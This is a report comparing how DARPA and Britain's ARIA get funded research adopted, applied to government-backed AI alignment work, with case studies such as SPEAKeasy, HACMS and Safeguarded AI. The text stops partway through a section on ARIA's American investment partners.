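# Who would use a government alignment agency's research, and how users would shape it

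## What is a transition customer, and what would an alignment agency hand over?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people mean them to have, and to find out whether they do. Companies that build AI do much of this work, and governments have begun to fund some of it. As with other public research, a result doesn't make anything safer on its own. A paper may describe a better way to train a language model, but no model behaves differently until someone who trains, deploys, tests or regulates AI adopts the method, and a funding agency usually does none of those things.

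In defence research, *transition* is when another organisation begins regularly using a funded project's result. The *transition customer* is the organisation that the research agency expects to take over the result, pay for it and use it. An agency has a *designated customer* if its mandate and place in government determine that customer in advance. For DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, this is the US military services. ARIA, a younger British agency partly modelled on DARPA, has no designated customer and must look for someone who wants what its projects produce. Without a customer, good work may go unused, but a customer who will pay for a result also has views on what it should be, and those views can influence which research the agency chooses.

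### When a result counts as handed over

The Pentagon has no standard definition of "transition", as Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported, so its agencies can choose their own. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines it in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) as moving new technology from research to military users. Richardson's *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), a study for DARPA itself, counted a product once a major development programme had taken it in, even if no unit in the field had received it. An earlier GAO review of Pentagon technology transition programmes found that about a quarter of projects had gone to other organisations, such as test centres, for further development. Most of the programmes did not track projects after the handover.

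An alignment agency could overestimate its success in the same way. A company might accept a monitoring tool, try it on one model and drop it before the next release, and an agency that tracked its tools only until delivery would record a success.

### Funder, customer, adopter, beneficiary

Four roles are easy to confuse. The funder pays for the research. The customer is the body that the funder expects to take over the result and pay for it from then on. An adopter is any organisation that uses the result, whether or not it pays or was named in advance. The beneficiary is whoever is better off because of that use. A company that invents a training method and applies it to its own models is funder, customer and adopter at once. In public research, different parties tend to hold these roles.

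The expected customers for a technology, its first adopter and the people who benefit from it can all be different, as they were for SPEAKeasy, a programme to build one military radio that could do in software what had previously taken several separate sets. As Richardson tells it, an Air Force laboratory paid for the first work, and in 1991 a Pentagon fund took over at the request of the Air Force and the Army, with DARPA as manager. When that money ended in 1993, DARPA became the funder. The radio did very well in an Army exercise in April 1996. Six months later a new DARPA director stopped the research and told the staff to hand it over at once, but the Army and the Air Force hesitated. The Army had no money for it in its forward plan, and the Air Force wanted a product rather than a technology. They eventually kept the work going at a low level. It was rescued when the DARPA programme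 manager happened to describe it at a retirement ceremony to an official from the Secretary of Defense's office, who got a joint radio programme started. The Navy, which had contributed no money, was the first service to use the technology, and the beneficiaries were the crews who could now talk to one another.

Drug supply is a civilian example. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme funds a team, led by the start-up HASH, that is working out how AI could safely help to run pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the trade, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now testing applications with industrial partners. ARIA is the funder, drug makers and distributors would be the adopters, and patients who get their medicines on time would be the beneficiaries. Patients have the most to gain but no part in deciding whether the work continues.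 The customer role is uncertain, because companies are taking part but nothing in ARIA's mandate commits any of them to carry the work on when the grant ends.

That last point also applies to alignment. If the aim is to prevent harm from AI systems, most of the people who benefit are members of the public, who will never buy an alignment tool, and those who do buy one will have their own reasons.

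### Customer pull

Richardson used "customer pull" to describe a strategy in which the agency works directly with a customer or starts from a need the customer has formally recognised. The opposite strategy, technology push, is to develop an idea first and then persuade a doubtful buyer. He estimated that about 74 per cent of the products DARPA delivered in the 1990s owed more to pull than to push, though he admits the line between the two is hard to draw cleanly.

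To discuss who steers alignment research, this report uses *customer pull* in a slightly wider sense, to mean any change in what an agency researches that comes from needing a particular customer to adopt the results. The change can be small and welcome, as when a customer's engineer points out that a tool is too slow. The agency can also drop a topic altogether because no customer wants the answer.

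There is a good case for accepting some of it. GAO examined ten DARPA programmes and counted military or commercial demand for the planned technology as one of the two most important factors in success. That demand was generally visible from the start. Yet DARPA's first director, Roy Johnson, warned in 1958 that if a requirement has to exist before the work begins, "then by definition it is no longer research".

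### Four public bodies

**DARPA**, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, was founded in 1958 and is part of the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. Its program managers, who each serve for a few years, pay companies and universities to try risky ideas, typically within three to five years. It has no laboratories of its own. Its budget for fiscal 2026 is $4.79 billion, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), and the request for 2027 is $5.04 billion.

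**ARIA**, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is an independent public body under Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its programme directors, the counterparts of DARPA's program managers, get money and wide freedom to design and run research programmes. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records that it had 15 programmes by March 2026. DSIT (2025) plans to give it £220 million in 2026/27, rising to £400 million in 2029/30.

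The UK **AI Security Institute** (AISI) is part of DSIT and tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. DSIT says AISI has tested more than 30 models and has over 100 technical staff. Its planned budget is £60 million a year up to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26, while ARIA's is set to nearly double.

The US **Center for AI Standards and Innovation** (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests commercial AI models and works with companies on voluntary standards. It is funded through the institute, so it is hard to give a budget figure comparable with those of the other three.

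DARPA and ARIA mostly commission research from others. AISI and CAISI test models, which makes them possible adopters of what a research agency funds.

### Where the research money stops

The Pentagon sorts its research and development spending by type of work, and its codes are useful for measuring how far an agency develops an idea. Category 6.1 is basic research, which the Congressional Research Service (1998) describes as producing new knowledge. Category 6.2 is applied research into ways to meet a recognised need. Category 6.3, advanced technology development, covers building components and prototypes and testing them in the field or in simulation. Together, these three categories make up the "science and technology" budget, which was $18.9 billion, or 13 per cent of the department's research and development money, in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense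 Primer* (2026). Later categories fund work that turns existing knowledge into equipment for current or near-term use.

An alignment idea could go through the same stages. A theorem about when a learning system will accept correction would be 6.1. A training method based on the theorem and tested on a small model would be 6.2, and a test of that method in a developer's full training run would be 6.3.

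DARPA's budget request for 2027 contains $388 million for basic research, $2.10 billion for applied research and $2.44 billion for advanced technology development. The rest is for management costs, with nothing for the later development categories. DARPA therefore needs a transition customer to pay for further development once it has a working prototype.

Testing a technology for particular uses can cost more than developing it. DARPA spent nearly $200 million over more than 15 years on high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier materials needed. According to Richardson, only 10 to 20 per cent of that went on early development, and the rest went on testing whether the material suited particular military uses. Often nobody wants to pay for this middle stage, because buyers ask for more mature technology than research agencies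 are willing to fund. Nextgov calls this gap by its usual name, the "valley of death". British budgets do not use the American codes, but ARIA faces the same gap, and it designs its programmes to reach the point where industry, government or investors can take over.

### What alignment research produces

Alignment research has several kinds of output, and they differ a good deal in how easily a stranger could use them.

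*Training methods* change what a model learns. In the best-known one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people preferred. Only an organisation that trains models can use such a method. It has to fit the method into its training process and check that the model has not become worse at the tasks people pay for.

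*Interpretability tools* let researchers examine a model's internal computations for signs of what it represents or aims at, instead of judging it by its answers alone. The tools generally need access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies with closed models rarely give outsiders that access.

*Tests and evaluations* put a model through set tasks and record what it does, such as whether it deceives a user or behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. They are easy to pass on to other organisations because much of an evaluation is ordinary software. AISI gives away its evaluation platform, Inspect. DSIT calls it an international reference point, but AISI is part of DSIT, so this is not an independent assessment.

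*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that software or a design meets a written specification. ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million to build an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents produce verified code, control systems and models. Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on cybersecurity. The guarantees apply to what the AI produces, not to the AI's own goals, and verified software can still fail if its specification leaves out something important.

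*Theory* covers more general questions, such as what it means for a system to have a goal, or under what conditions training produces the goal the trainers wanted. Its first readers are other researchers, and years may pass before anyone can build something with it.

*Standards* turn findings into shared procedures that specify which tests to run, how to report them, and what evidence is enough. They are easy to copy, but it is hard to get enough organisations to agree on one and then to give them a reason to follow it.

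Research on *AI control* spans these kinds. It allows for the possibility that a system's goals are wrong or unknown, and looks for ways to limit what the system can do, keep people able to oversee it, and show that the limits hold. Control is one of the three themes of AI Forge, a programme that DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) run in collaboration with CAISI. The other two are interpretability and resistance to deliberate attack. NSF says the programme exists because many of the AI problems that matter most for national security get little attention, as they have no immediate commercial application. That reasoning is relevant to all the outputs above. Defence agencies at least have budgets to make up for the lack of commercial interest, but problems that matter mainly to the public may have neither commercial demand nor a ministry to fund work on them.

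The last column below is inferred from who would gain, since few of these markets exist yet. "Developers" are frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

| Output | Who could use it | What they would need | Does anyone have a reason to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Developers; makers of smaller open models | Evidence that the method works at full scale and does not make the model less useful | Developers, if it also improves the product; much less so if it only prevents rare or distant harms |
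| Interpretability tools | Developers; AISI and CAISI; outside auditors | Access to weights; tools that keep up with new models; staff who can read the results | Developers, to find faults; outsiders mostly with public money or under a legal duty |
| Tests and evaluations | Developers; government testers; regulators; large buyers of AI | Access to the model; agreed pass marks; new tests as models improve | Government testers and cautious buyers; developers when buyers or rules ask for results |
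| Formal verification | Makers of security-critical software and chips; infrastructure operators; defence agencies | A precise specification; tools that ordinary engineers can run | Yes, where a failure or an attack would be very expensive; hardly anyone elsewhere |
| Control measures | Organisations that deploy AI agents; developers; defence agencies | Authority over what the system can reach; people to review warnings | Operators who would bear the cost of a failure themselves |
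| Theory | Other researchers | A further project that turns the theory into a method | Almost nobody except public and charitable funders |
| Standards | Regulators; auditors; insurers; purchasing departments | Sound tests behind the text; broad agreement; someone to enforce it | Companies will pay to comply once laws or contracts refer to the standard; few will pay for the research underneath |

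## How far do the military services steer DARPA's research?

The military services influence what DARPA studies, but less than the formal arrangement suggests. Much of the pressure on DARPA to be useful to them has come from Congress or from DARPA's own directors. The services have large budgets and a constant need for new technology, and most alignment research has no customer like that. Their limited influence on DARPA shows that a designated customer does not necessarily take control of a research agenda.

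DARPA's founders wanted it to have some distance from the military services. In 1957, as the Pentagon was preparing to create DARPA, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy asked for an agency that would make sure "no important thing remains undone because it does not fit somebody's mission" (quoted in Richardson's study). DARPA was supposed to work on things the services would neglect, then persuade the services to adopt the results.

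### From pitch to handover

A programme usually begins with one program manager and an idea. To get funding, the manager has to answer a list of questions that George Heilmeier wrote as DARPA's director in the mid-1970s and that the agency still uses. The manager has to state the programme's aim without jargon, describe how people pursue it today and where current practice falls short, and explain what is new in the approach and why it should work. The manager also has to say who cares and what difference success would make. The remaining questions cover risks, cost, time, and the mid-term and final "exams" that will show whether the work is succeeding.

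Military users first come into DARPA's assessment of a proposal at the question "Who cares?" A program manager can answer without a general's endorsement, by arguing that commanders would want something they haven't yet imagined, but an officer who will vouch for the need makes the case easier. The exams used to check a program's progress also favour work that can show a result within a few years. A proposal to study how learning systems come to have goals would struggle to show either a military need or an early result.

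Before committing to a full programme, DARPA may pay for small early studies called seedlings, which it describes as moving a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". This is a good time to talk to the services, because the problem can still be changed. An officer might point out that a sensor is too heavy to carry, or that the enemy will jam it. Richardson points out that program managers need to understand the conditions in which people will use their technology. Managers look for customers across all the services, whereas most military research offices deal with one or two groups of users. This gives them some freedom, since a manager whom the Army turns down can try the Navy, which became the first user of SPEAKeasy.

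A service can lend people and places to test a technology once it is ready for testing. Defense One's *GAO*, a news report on the federal auditors' 2015 study of DARPA, gives the example of RadioMap, a programme to help the military make better use of the radio spectrum. The Marine Corps was helping to test the system as it entered its third phase, and DARPA hoped to have it in use in 2017. Such tests give the user a say in what counts as good performance, and let officers see a technology working before anyone asks them to pay for it.

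The services have the most power over DARPA's research at the end of a project. DARPA's money stops at the prototype, so a service that wants the technology usually has to find a place for it in its own budget. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) describes a process in which each service's research organisations list the projects they want, with costs, in a planning document called the program objective memorandum. Senior officials review it, the surviving proposals go into the President's budget, and Congress appropriates the money. The process can take almost two years. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees DARPA, takes part in the review but has no legal authority to certify the services' budgets, so he can do little to make a service pay for something DARPA has built.

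This timetable pushes program managers to find a sponsor early. For funding to be ready when a four-year programme ends, a service has to propose it about halfway through, when there may be little to show. A manager without a sponsor by then faces a funding gap of a year or more, during which the research team may break up. Managers therefore have a reason to shape a programme around a problem that some service already recognises. A service can refuse to buy the results, but it has no authority to tell DARPA what to study.

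Richardson found that about 60 per cent of the products DARPA delivered in the 1990s went straight to a service's acquisition organisation. Another 30 per cent went to companies that developed them further with their own money and then sold them to a service, and 10 per cent went to service laboratories. His team rated the products that went through companies highest for impact on average. Those products were also more mature when they left DARPA, so the companies may simply have chosen the most promising ones.

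All these percentages describe successes, including the 74 per cent of delivered products that Richardson credited mainly to customer pull. Programmes that delivered nothing are missing from that figure, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of DARPA's research began with a customer. His team, working under a DARPA contract, documented more than 120 successful handovers but did not try to record all the failures.

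### What the auditors found in 2015

In 2015 GAO tried to find out how often DARPA's work reached military users. It started with the 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, but could not produce an overall figure because DARPA defined and recorded outcomes too inconsistently. One disputed case, reported by Nextgov, was a project to keep algae and barnacles off ships' hulls. DARPA counted it as a transition because the work had gone on to further development, but GAO did not because the funding had ended.

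GAO drew its four factors in successful transition from a random sample of ten of the 150 programmes. It gave most weight to demand and a link to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest, both usually present from the start. The other two factors, which appeared later, were collaboration with organisations that might take over the result and success in meeting clearly defined technical goals.

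The role of demand is only limited evidence that the military services steer DARPA's research. GAO counted commercial demand along with military demand, and ten programmes are a small basis for ranking causes. The importance of DARPA's own sustained interest is evidence against customer control, because an agency that followed its customer's wishes from year to year would find it hard to stay in one field long enough to develop such an interest.

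The audit's main criticism was that DARPA prioritised creating radical technology over transition. Its leaders left transition to individual programme managers and gave them little training in it. They regularly reviewed each programme's progress, but not its transition plan. DARPA also stayed out of most of the Pentagon's programmes for moving technology into use, apart from the small-business schemes that the law requires. It said its own programmes were too short to qualify. An earlier GAO review had found that most of those Pentagon programmes formally check whether a technology is mature enough and in demand. DARPA's managers could proceed without passing such a check.

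GAO recommended that DARPA assess transition plans at its existing milestone reviews, expand training for programme managers, and publish more technical data from finished programmes. The Defense Department partly agreed with the first two and rejected the third. In August 2016 it told GAO that it would not order DARPA's director to carry out any of them. It argued that the director already discussed transition during each programme, and that training tailored to each programme suited managers who stayed only a few years. DARPA later moved its transition staff into a Warfighter Engagement Team that reported directly to the director and deputy director. In 2018 DARPA said it planned no further action in response to the recommendations, and GAO closed all three as not implemented.

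When auditors wanted DARPA to pay more attention to military users, the Pentagon refused and defended the director's discretion. This suggests that the services had not simply taken control of the agency, because the Pentagon should then have welcomed the auditors' advice. However, the refusal came from the department's research leadership, and the services themselves may have been less content with the arrangement.

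But even when the handover is neglected, the services can influence what DARPA studies without making any demands. DARPA recruits people who want to solve military problems and asks them who would care about the answer. A program manager may therefore spend four years on a sensor and never find out whether the Army adopted it. GAO's audit is good evidence that the services did not control how programmes ended, but much weaker evidence about what DARPA never considered funding.

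### Congress, directors and the military user

DARPA's computing research is a better test because its agenda visibly changed. In November 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from using that year's research money for any project without a direct and apparent relation to a specific military function. The rule became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, who wanted civilian agencies to pay for general science. A year later Congress relaxed the rule to allow projects that the Secretary of Defense thought had a potential relation to a military function.

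The immediate cuts were small. By most accounts, the Pentagon reviewed its academic research and dropped a few per cent of projects, worth less than $10 million. DARPA's range of research narrowed more than those cuts suggest. In 1972 it passed its network of twelve university materials laboratories to the National Science Foundation. It kept the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which had carried its first message three weeks before the original amendment became law. Researchers and program managers got used to giving a military reason for work they would have wanted to do anyway. The services had not asked for any of this, and their own research offices stood to lose projects too.

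Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion, is a stronger case of pull. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, wanted general capabilities such as machine vision, speech understanding and faster parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once. Robert Cooper, the director, wanted applications that Congress and the services could understand and support. The plan DARPA published in October 1983 asked for $600 million over the first five years and offered the Army a driverless vehicle, Air Force pilots an electronic assistant, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle.

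These applications shaped the research by setting deadlines for work on vision and planning and directing money towards contractors who could build demonstrators. They were less successful at getting the services to use the results. The Army's vehicle could follow roads at a test site near Denver, but DARPA wound the project down in the late 1980s and the Army did not adopt it. The Navy's application did better, and the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii began using planning software from it. The most lasting contribution was arguably to parallel computing, which was part of the general technology that Kahn had wanted to fund rather than any one service's application.

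The services' needs did influence DARPA's research in this case, but DARPA's director, Cooper, had brought those needs in himself. He needed something to show the people who controlled the money, and the services' problems gave him that. The leaders of an alignment agency might likewise choose demonstrations for a ministry that had never asked for them, because "alignment" alone is hard to defend at a budget hearing.

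The next dispute was over university funding. In April 2005, John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that DARPA's spending on university computer science had fallen from $214 million in fiscal 2001, the year Tony Tether became director, to $123 million in 2004. DARPA's total spending on computer science rose from $546 million to $583 million over the same years, so the universities' share fell from 39 per cent to 21 per cent.

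Leading computer scientists, including Edward Lazowska and David Patterson, argued that DARPA was abandoning the long-term funding that had helped create the internet. They objected to go/no-go decisions on projects every 12 to 18 months, and to secrecy rules that made it hard for universities to take part. Tether told the House Science Committee in May 2005 that DARPA's mission had not changed. He said the agency chose problems and then funded whichever disciplines could help solve them. Much of its newer work crossed disciplines, he said, so a count of computer science funding missed some of what universities received. DARPA also pointed to programmes that Congress had cancelled, and to work that had become classified or had reached a stage better suited to companies.

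That reply explains where the money went, but it does not show that computer scientists could still get support for open-ended work. Wartime urgency probably had some effect, but the frequent go/no-go reviews were a management choice. When Regina Dugan succeeded Tether in 2009, she made better relations with universities an early priority. The change of director altered DARPA's attitude to long-term research, although its mandate and customers stayed the same.

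### HACMS

The DARPA programme most relevant to alignment is probably High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), because its product was assurance. It began in 2012 and aimed to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely, using mathematical proof to rule out whole classes of software error. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the main published account, was written by people who ran the programme, so it is probably somewhat too enthusiastic, but the tests it describes were demanding.

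DARPA began HACMS after two existing pieces of verified software persuaded it that the programme had a chance, not because a service had asked for such software. One was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what everything else can do. The other was CompCert, a compiler, which translates programmers' code into machine instructions. Mathematicians and computer scientists had already proved important properties of both.

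DARPA planned for a user from the start. It paired each experimental vehicle, which all the researchers could study, with a "transition" vehicle that only researchers connected to its maker could examine. For aircraft, the experimental vehicle was a small open-source quadcopter, and the transition vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

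First, professional attackers spent six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one test, they took over the quadcopter in flight after crashing its operator's computer.

The research team then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved three main things about it. The software would not misuse memory in the ways many attacks depend on. The quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. And any valid message that reached it would eventually affect the motors. The new system had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code but could do only about 80 per cent of the original's navigation between GPS waypoints. The attackers got another six weeks and full access to the design but could not break in wirelessly.

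The proofs covered only part of the problem. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and this test excluded physical attacks. The proofs also did not rule out a jammer stopping messages from reaching the quadcopter.

In the second phase, the needs of the transition vehicle changed the research, and probably improved it. The team redesigned the quadcopter to be more like Boeing's helicopter, with two processors instead of one. They also added ordinary, unverified software for a camera, since manufacturers can rarely replace everything in a vehicle. The researchers used seL4 to isolate this software from the safety-critical code, then gave the attackers full control of the unverified part. The attackers could destroy the camera program, but they could not get out of its compartment or disturb the flight. Boeing's helicopter flew with HACMS software 18 months ahead of plan, and its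 safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. Without the helicopter as a target, the researchers might have kept working on a vehicle with no old software, which would have been much less useful.

Adoption was slower. In the third phase, the researchers studied how their methods could help several military programmes, including ones for small ground robots, kits to make transport vehicles drive themselves, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Each study produced a report on which HACMS technologies would be useful, and some included a trial on part of the system. By this report's definition, that is interest from possible customers, not yet transition. Fisher and colleagues hoped military agencies would start requiring proofs of correctness in their contracts, so that companies would learn to supply them and could then build safer civilian products such as pacemakers.

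The budget calendar may have made this harder. HACMS had three phases of 18 months each. To have money ready when the programme ended, a service would have had to propose the spending about two and a half years in, before the helicopter tests at the end of the second phase.

Cost was another obstacle. The seL4 team spent about two person-years designing and writing the microkernel and eleven more proving it correct. The code came to about 10,000 lines and the proof to about 480,000. Few engineers could do such work, and one 2006 estimate put the number of experts worldwide below 5,000. Fisher and colleagues thought that many software companies would find full proofs too expensive unless regulators, insurers or liability law gave them an incentive. A buyer impressed by the result might therefore still choose cheaper software.

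Some of the technology did find users. Fisher and colleagues describe seL4 as a practical system that industry was adopting. DARPA has since funded further programmes, including CASE and PROVERS, to help defence engineers use such tools, which suggests that the services were not routinely buying verified software. HACMS had a designated customer, a working military-style demonstration and an unusually clear test of success, but it still did not lead quickly to regular use across the services.

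### A stronger push towards use in 2025 and 2026

DARPA's current leaders put more emphasis on getting technology into use. Stephen Winchell became its 24th director in May 2025. According to DARPA's profile, *Stephen Winchell*, he previously led AI and autonomy work at the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office. Before that he was chief engineer of Project Maven, which brought machine learning into military intelligence. Both jobs put him closer to military users than a career in basic research would have.

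A year into his job as DARPA's director, Winchell argued that the agency's space portfolio should be less a collection of high-risk experiments and more a channel to the commercial market, according to ISS Tracker's *DARPA chief says agency must harness commercial space boom* (2026). He said DARPA should use its tolerance for technical risk to turn commercial advances into prototypes that reach military operators sooner. He was talking about space, where private companies now lead in launch and satellite manufacturing. The same reasoning could apply to AI, where it would favour adapting companies' models for military use over studying questions that the companies ignore.

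Winchell's superiors want speed too. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who oversees DARPA, told senators on 19 May 2026 that his mandate was to deliver "battlefield-ready technology" (transcript in Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). After consulting the services and intelligence experts, he had cut the department's list of critical technology areas from 14 to six, including applied artificial intelligence.

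Michael also told the senators that he had brought six organisations together under his leadership. DARPA is one of them, but GAO already listed it under his office in December 2025. The six also include the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which puts AI systems into use across the department. GAO listed neither under his office in December. Michael now oversees both DARPA and organisations that could adopt its technology, so DARPA may be able to find a customer without first winning over a military service.

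The services are also asking for quicker results. At the same hearing, Chris Manning, the Army's research chief, said the Army's 2027 budget request reduced funding for basic research and increased it for applied research. A new Army scheme for testing technology with soldiers requires evidence of demand before any large investment. The Navy has set up an office to get important equipment to the fleet within three years. Fewer customers like these will buy research that needs ten years to mature, regardless of what DARPA's program managers think of it.

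The Pentagon has broadened what it counts as success. Under a memorandum that three under secretaries signed in August 2022, transfers to industry and to other government agencies count as transitions, as does new equipment in military use. The department formally set up a group to track such transfers in February 2024, and that work was still under way in August 2025. DARPA could therefore claim a transition if an AI company or a civilian testing body adopted an alignment method, even if no military service wanted it.

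DARPA still has room for work without an obvious buyer, in its basic research budget and in programmes such as AI Forge. The services have separate budgets, which limits how far anyone in the Pentagon can force them to take over DARPA's prototypes. GAO has asked Congress to consider giving the Under Secretary authority to certify those budgets, so that they match the department's priorities more closely. That could help prototypes survive after DARPA's funding ends. It would also give the Under Secretary, who oversees DARPA, more influence over what the agency's customers buy, and make it harder for program managers to ignore what he wants.

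## How does ARIA get research used without a designated customer?

No part of the British government has a budget for taking over what ARIA's projects produce, whereas DARPA can hope that a military service will fund a prototype. MPs argued about this before ARIA existed, and its leaders have since tried several ways to find users for its research. In Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme closest to alignment, the search for users may also have changed what the researchers work on.

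### The argument over a customer in 2021

The government promised £800 million for a British ARPA in March 2020 without saying what the agency would work on. In February 2021 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *A new UK research funding agency*, called the plan "a brand in search of a product". The MPs complained that ministers had picked DARPA as a model before deciding what the new agency should do. The committee thought it should concentrate on a small number of nationally important missions.

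The bill that ministers published a month later still named no mission. On 14 April, DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, emphasised the value of a clear mission to the committee of MPs examining the bill (Public Bill Committee, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*, 2021). DARPA's own mission is to prevent technological surprises to the United States and to create them for its enemies. A program manager choosing between two promising ideas can ask which does more for that mission.

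A mission alone would not guarantee ARIA a customer. Opposition MPs proposed that ARIA spend its first ten years helping Britain reach net zero carbon emissions. Programme directors would then have known which problems mattered, but no energy company would have had to buy the results. A formal link to the Ministry of Defence could have provided both a purpose and a buyer.

The main argument for a defence link is procurement. Armed forces will pay for an expensive early version of a technology if it gives them an advantage, and their orders keep the maker in business while the price comes down. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, raised this with ARIA's leaders in November 2024. In the transcript, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2024), she describes DARPA as having "a big master, with a big budget, which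 can do the pull-through", and asks how ARIA, with no such relationship, would ever turn its science into something like GPS.

She later weakened her case by saying that Britain's defence ministry was not known for backing British inventions. If she was right, a defence link would have given the ministry influence over ARIA's research, with little prospect of large orders. The Pentagon also has far more to spend than the ministry. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, told the peers that Britain does not have $900 billion a year.

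Ministers rejected a fixed mission for ARIA. They argued that its own leaders and programme directors should choose its subjects, and that it needed independence from government to take risks that other funders avoid. Under the 2022 ARIA Act, the agency must consider economic growth, scientific innovation and the quality of life in Britain, which rules out few subjects.

Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, came to think the broad mandate helped the agency recruit. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), he gives the example of Nathan Wolfe, a virologist who moved from Stanford because he could think of no other agency that would let him pursue his idea. Gur had also told the Lords that because ARIA does no secret work, it can publish its plans and attract people it would otherwise never have met.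 Both points are plausible, although he had an interest in defending the arrangement. But they concern the quality of the research, and the critics of 2021 had mainly doubted whether anyone would use it.

### How ARIA looks for users

An ARIA programme director first defines an "opportunity space", a field that looks important and neglected, and then writes a thesis for a specific programme within it. ARIA publishes these documents and invites comments before it commits money. It also holds workshops, including one on engineering plants where most of the 65 or so attendees knew fewer than five others in the room. ARIA publishes the documents mainly to find researchers, but Clifford told the Lords that talking to outsiders at this stage also gives it "at least some plan" for when its own funding stops.

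Gur listed four tests a programme must pass. If it succeeds, it must have a reasonable chance of transforming something important, nobody else should already be funding the same work, the goal must be clear, and the design must be responsible. A proposal can pass all four without naming a user, whereas DARPA's managers have to answer "Who cares?" before they get any money.

ARIA also does not ask the institutions it funds to find matching funds. Many funders treat a partner's contribution as a sign of demand, but Gur saw it as a warning because it would suggest that the idea was already a priority for someone, and ARIA looks for ideas that nobody else will back. The policy fits ARIA's purpose, but ARIA loses an easy early test of whether anyone wants the result.

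ARIA did consult possible adopters in its programme on AI hardware. Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer who had worked in a start-up, wanted to make AI computing much cheaper and more energy-efficient. He talked to AI companies and to "hyperscalers", the firms that run the largest data centres, and set a target of a 1,000-fold improvement. Gur said this was large enough to make the industry reconsider its supply chains and investments, and so far beyond the companies' own plans that they were unlikely to attempt it.

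Bramhavar had already chosen to work on computing, but he used the companies' answers to judge how good a result would have to be before anyone changed their plans. A tenfold gain might have led to excellent papers but no orders. An alignment agency could ask developers a similar question, such as how much performance they would give up for a safer training method, and use the answers to set its targets.

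The peers asked what would happen to a project heading for a 100-fold gain. Gur said ARIA would go back to the original reasoning, and would probably stop or redirect the project if it still took a 1,000-fold gain to change companies' minds. But Clifford expected that in many cases nobody could tell a 10-fold gain from a 1,000-fold one during ARIA's funding, because finding out would take capital that ARIA doesn't have and others would have to provide.

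ARIA relies heavily on entrepreneurs and investors to get its research used. Its "activation partners" work alongside the research teams and look for ways to turn results into companies or services. Some are venture capital firms. Another, Cambridge University Health Partners, works with a programme on devices that interact with the brain, helping it prepare for regulators, patients and hospitals. The universities and companies that do the research keep the intellectual property, though ARIA's terms require an extra royalty if that property ends up with a licensee outside Britain. Clifford defended letting them keep it by saying that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value they create, so the country gains much more from wide adoption than from owning a share.

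The government could be a customer for some programmes, but Clifford said it was not central to them because it buys on too small a scale. He wanted ARIA's teams to look for customers around the world. Gur had helped found ARPA-E, an American energy agency that also could not count on the government as a buyer, and he brought its emphasis on start-ups to ARIA.

ARIA's recruitment has moved in the same direction. About three-quarters of its first programme directors came mainly from universities, and ARIA deliberately looked for people from industry and start-ups for the next group. Gur told MPs in September 2025 that entrepreneurs were quicker to see where the value would be, but that too much attention to commercial outcomes would deprive ARIA of its chance to do something transformative. Companies can influence research in this way without asking for anything, because a programme director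 who has spent ten years selling products will probably notice problems that customers would pay to solve.

ARIA also expects other funders to take over quickly. Its programmes last three to five years by default, and Clifford told the MPs that if a line of work still depends on ARIA after that, ARIA has failed. Allison Gardner, a member of the committee, objected that a team doing something entirely new may need three years just to get its apparatus working, and would then have to spend its time looking for money. Gur replied that a second or third programme could follow if the first had taught ARIA enough.

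Clifford's rule makes sense for a brain implant or a computer chip, which ought to attract investors if it works. The rule suits alignment theory less well, because an agency that mostly talks to venture capitalists may have no public or charitable funder ready to take over the funding.

By September 2025, Gur counted about seven start-ups that had come out of ARIA's work and seven organisations that had set up British subsidiaries to take part. These early results suggest that people want to work in the fields ARIA has chosen, but it will take longer to find out whether anyone regularly uses the technology.

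### American investors and a chair at Anthropic

The Lords returned to the subject on 8 September 2026, when they questioned Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA and later succeeded Gur at ARIA. According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of the activation partners were based in the United States. He feared they would become "acquisition partners" that passed the best of ARIA's intellectual property to foreign investors. He said Britain could attract money for discoveries but had trouble turning them into businesses.

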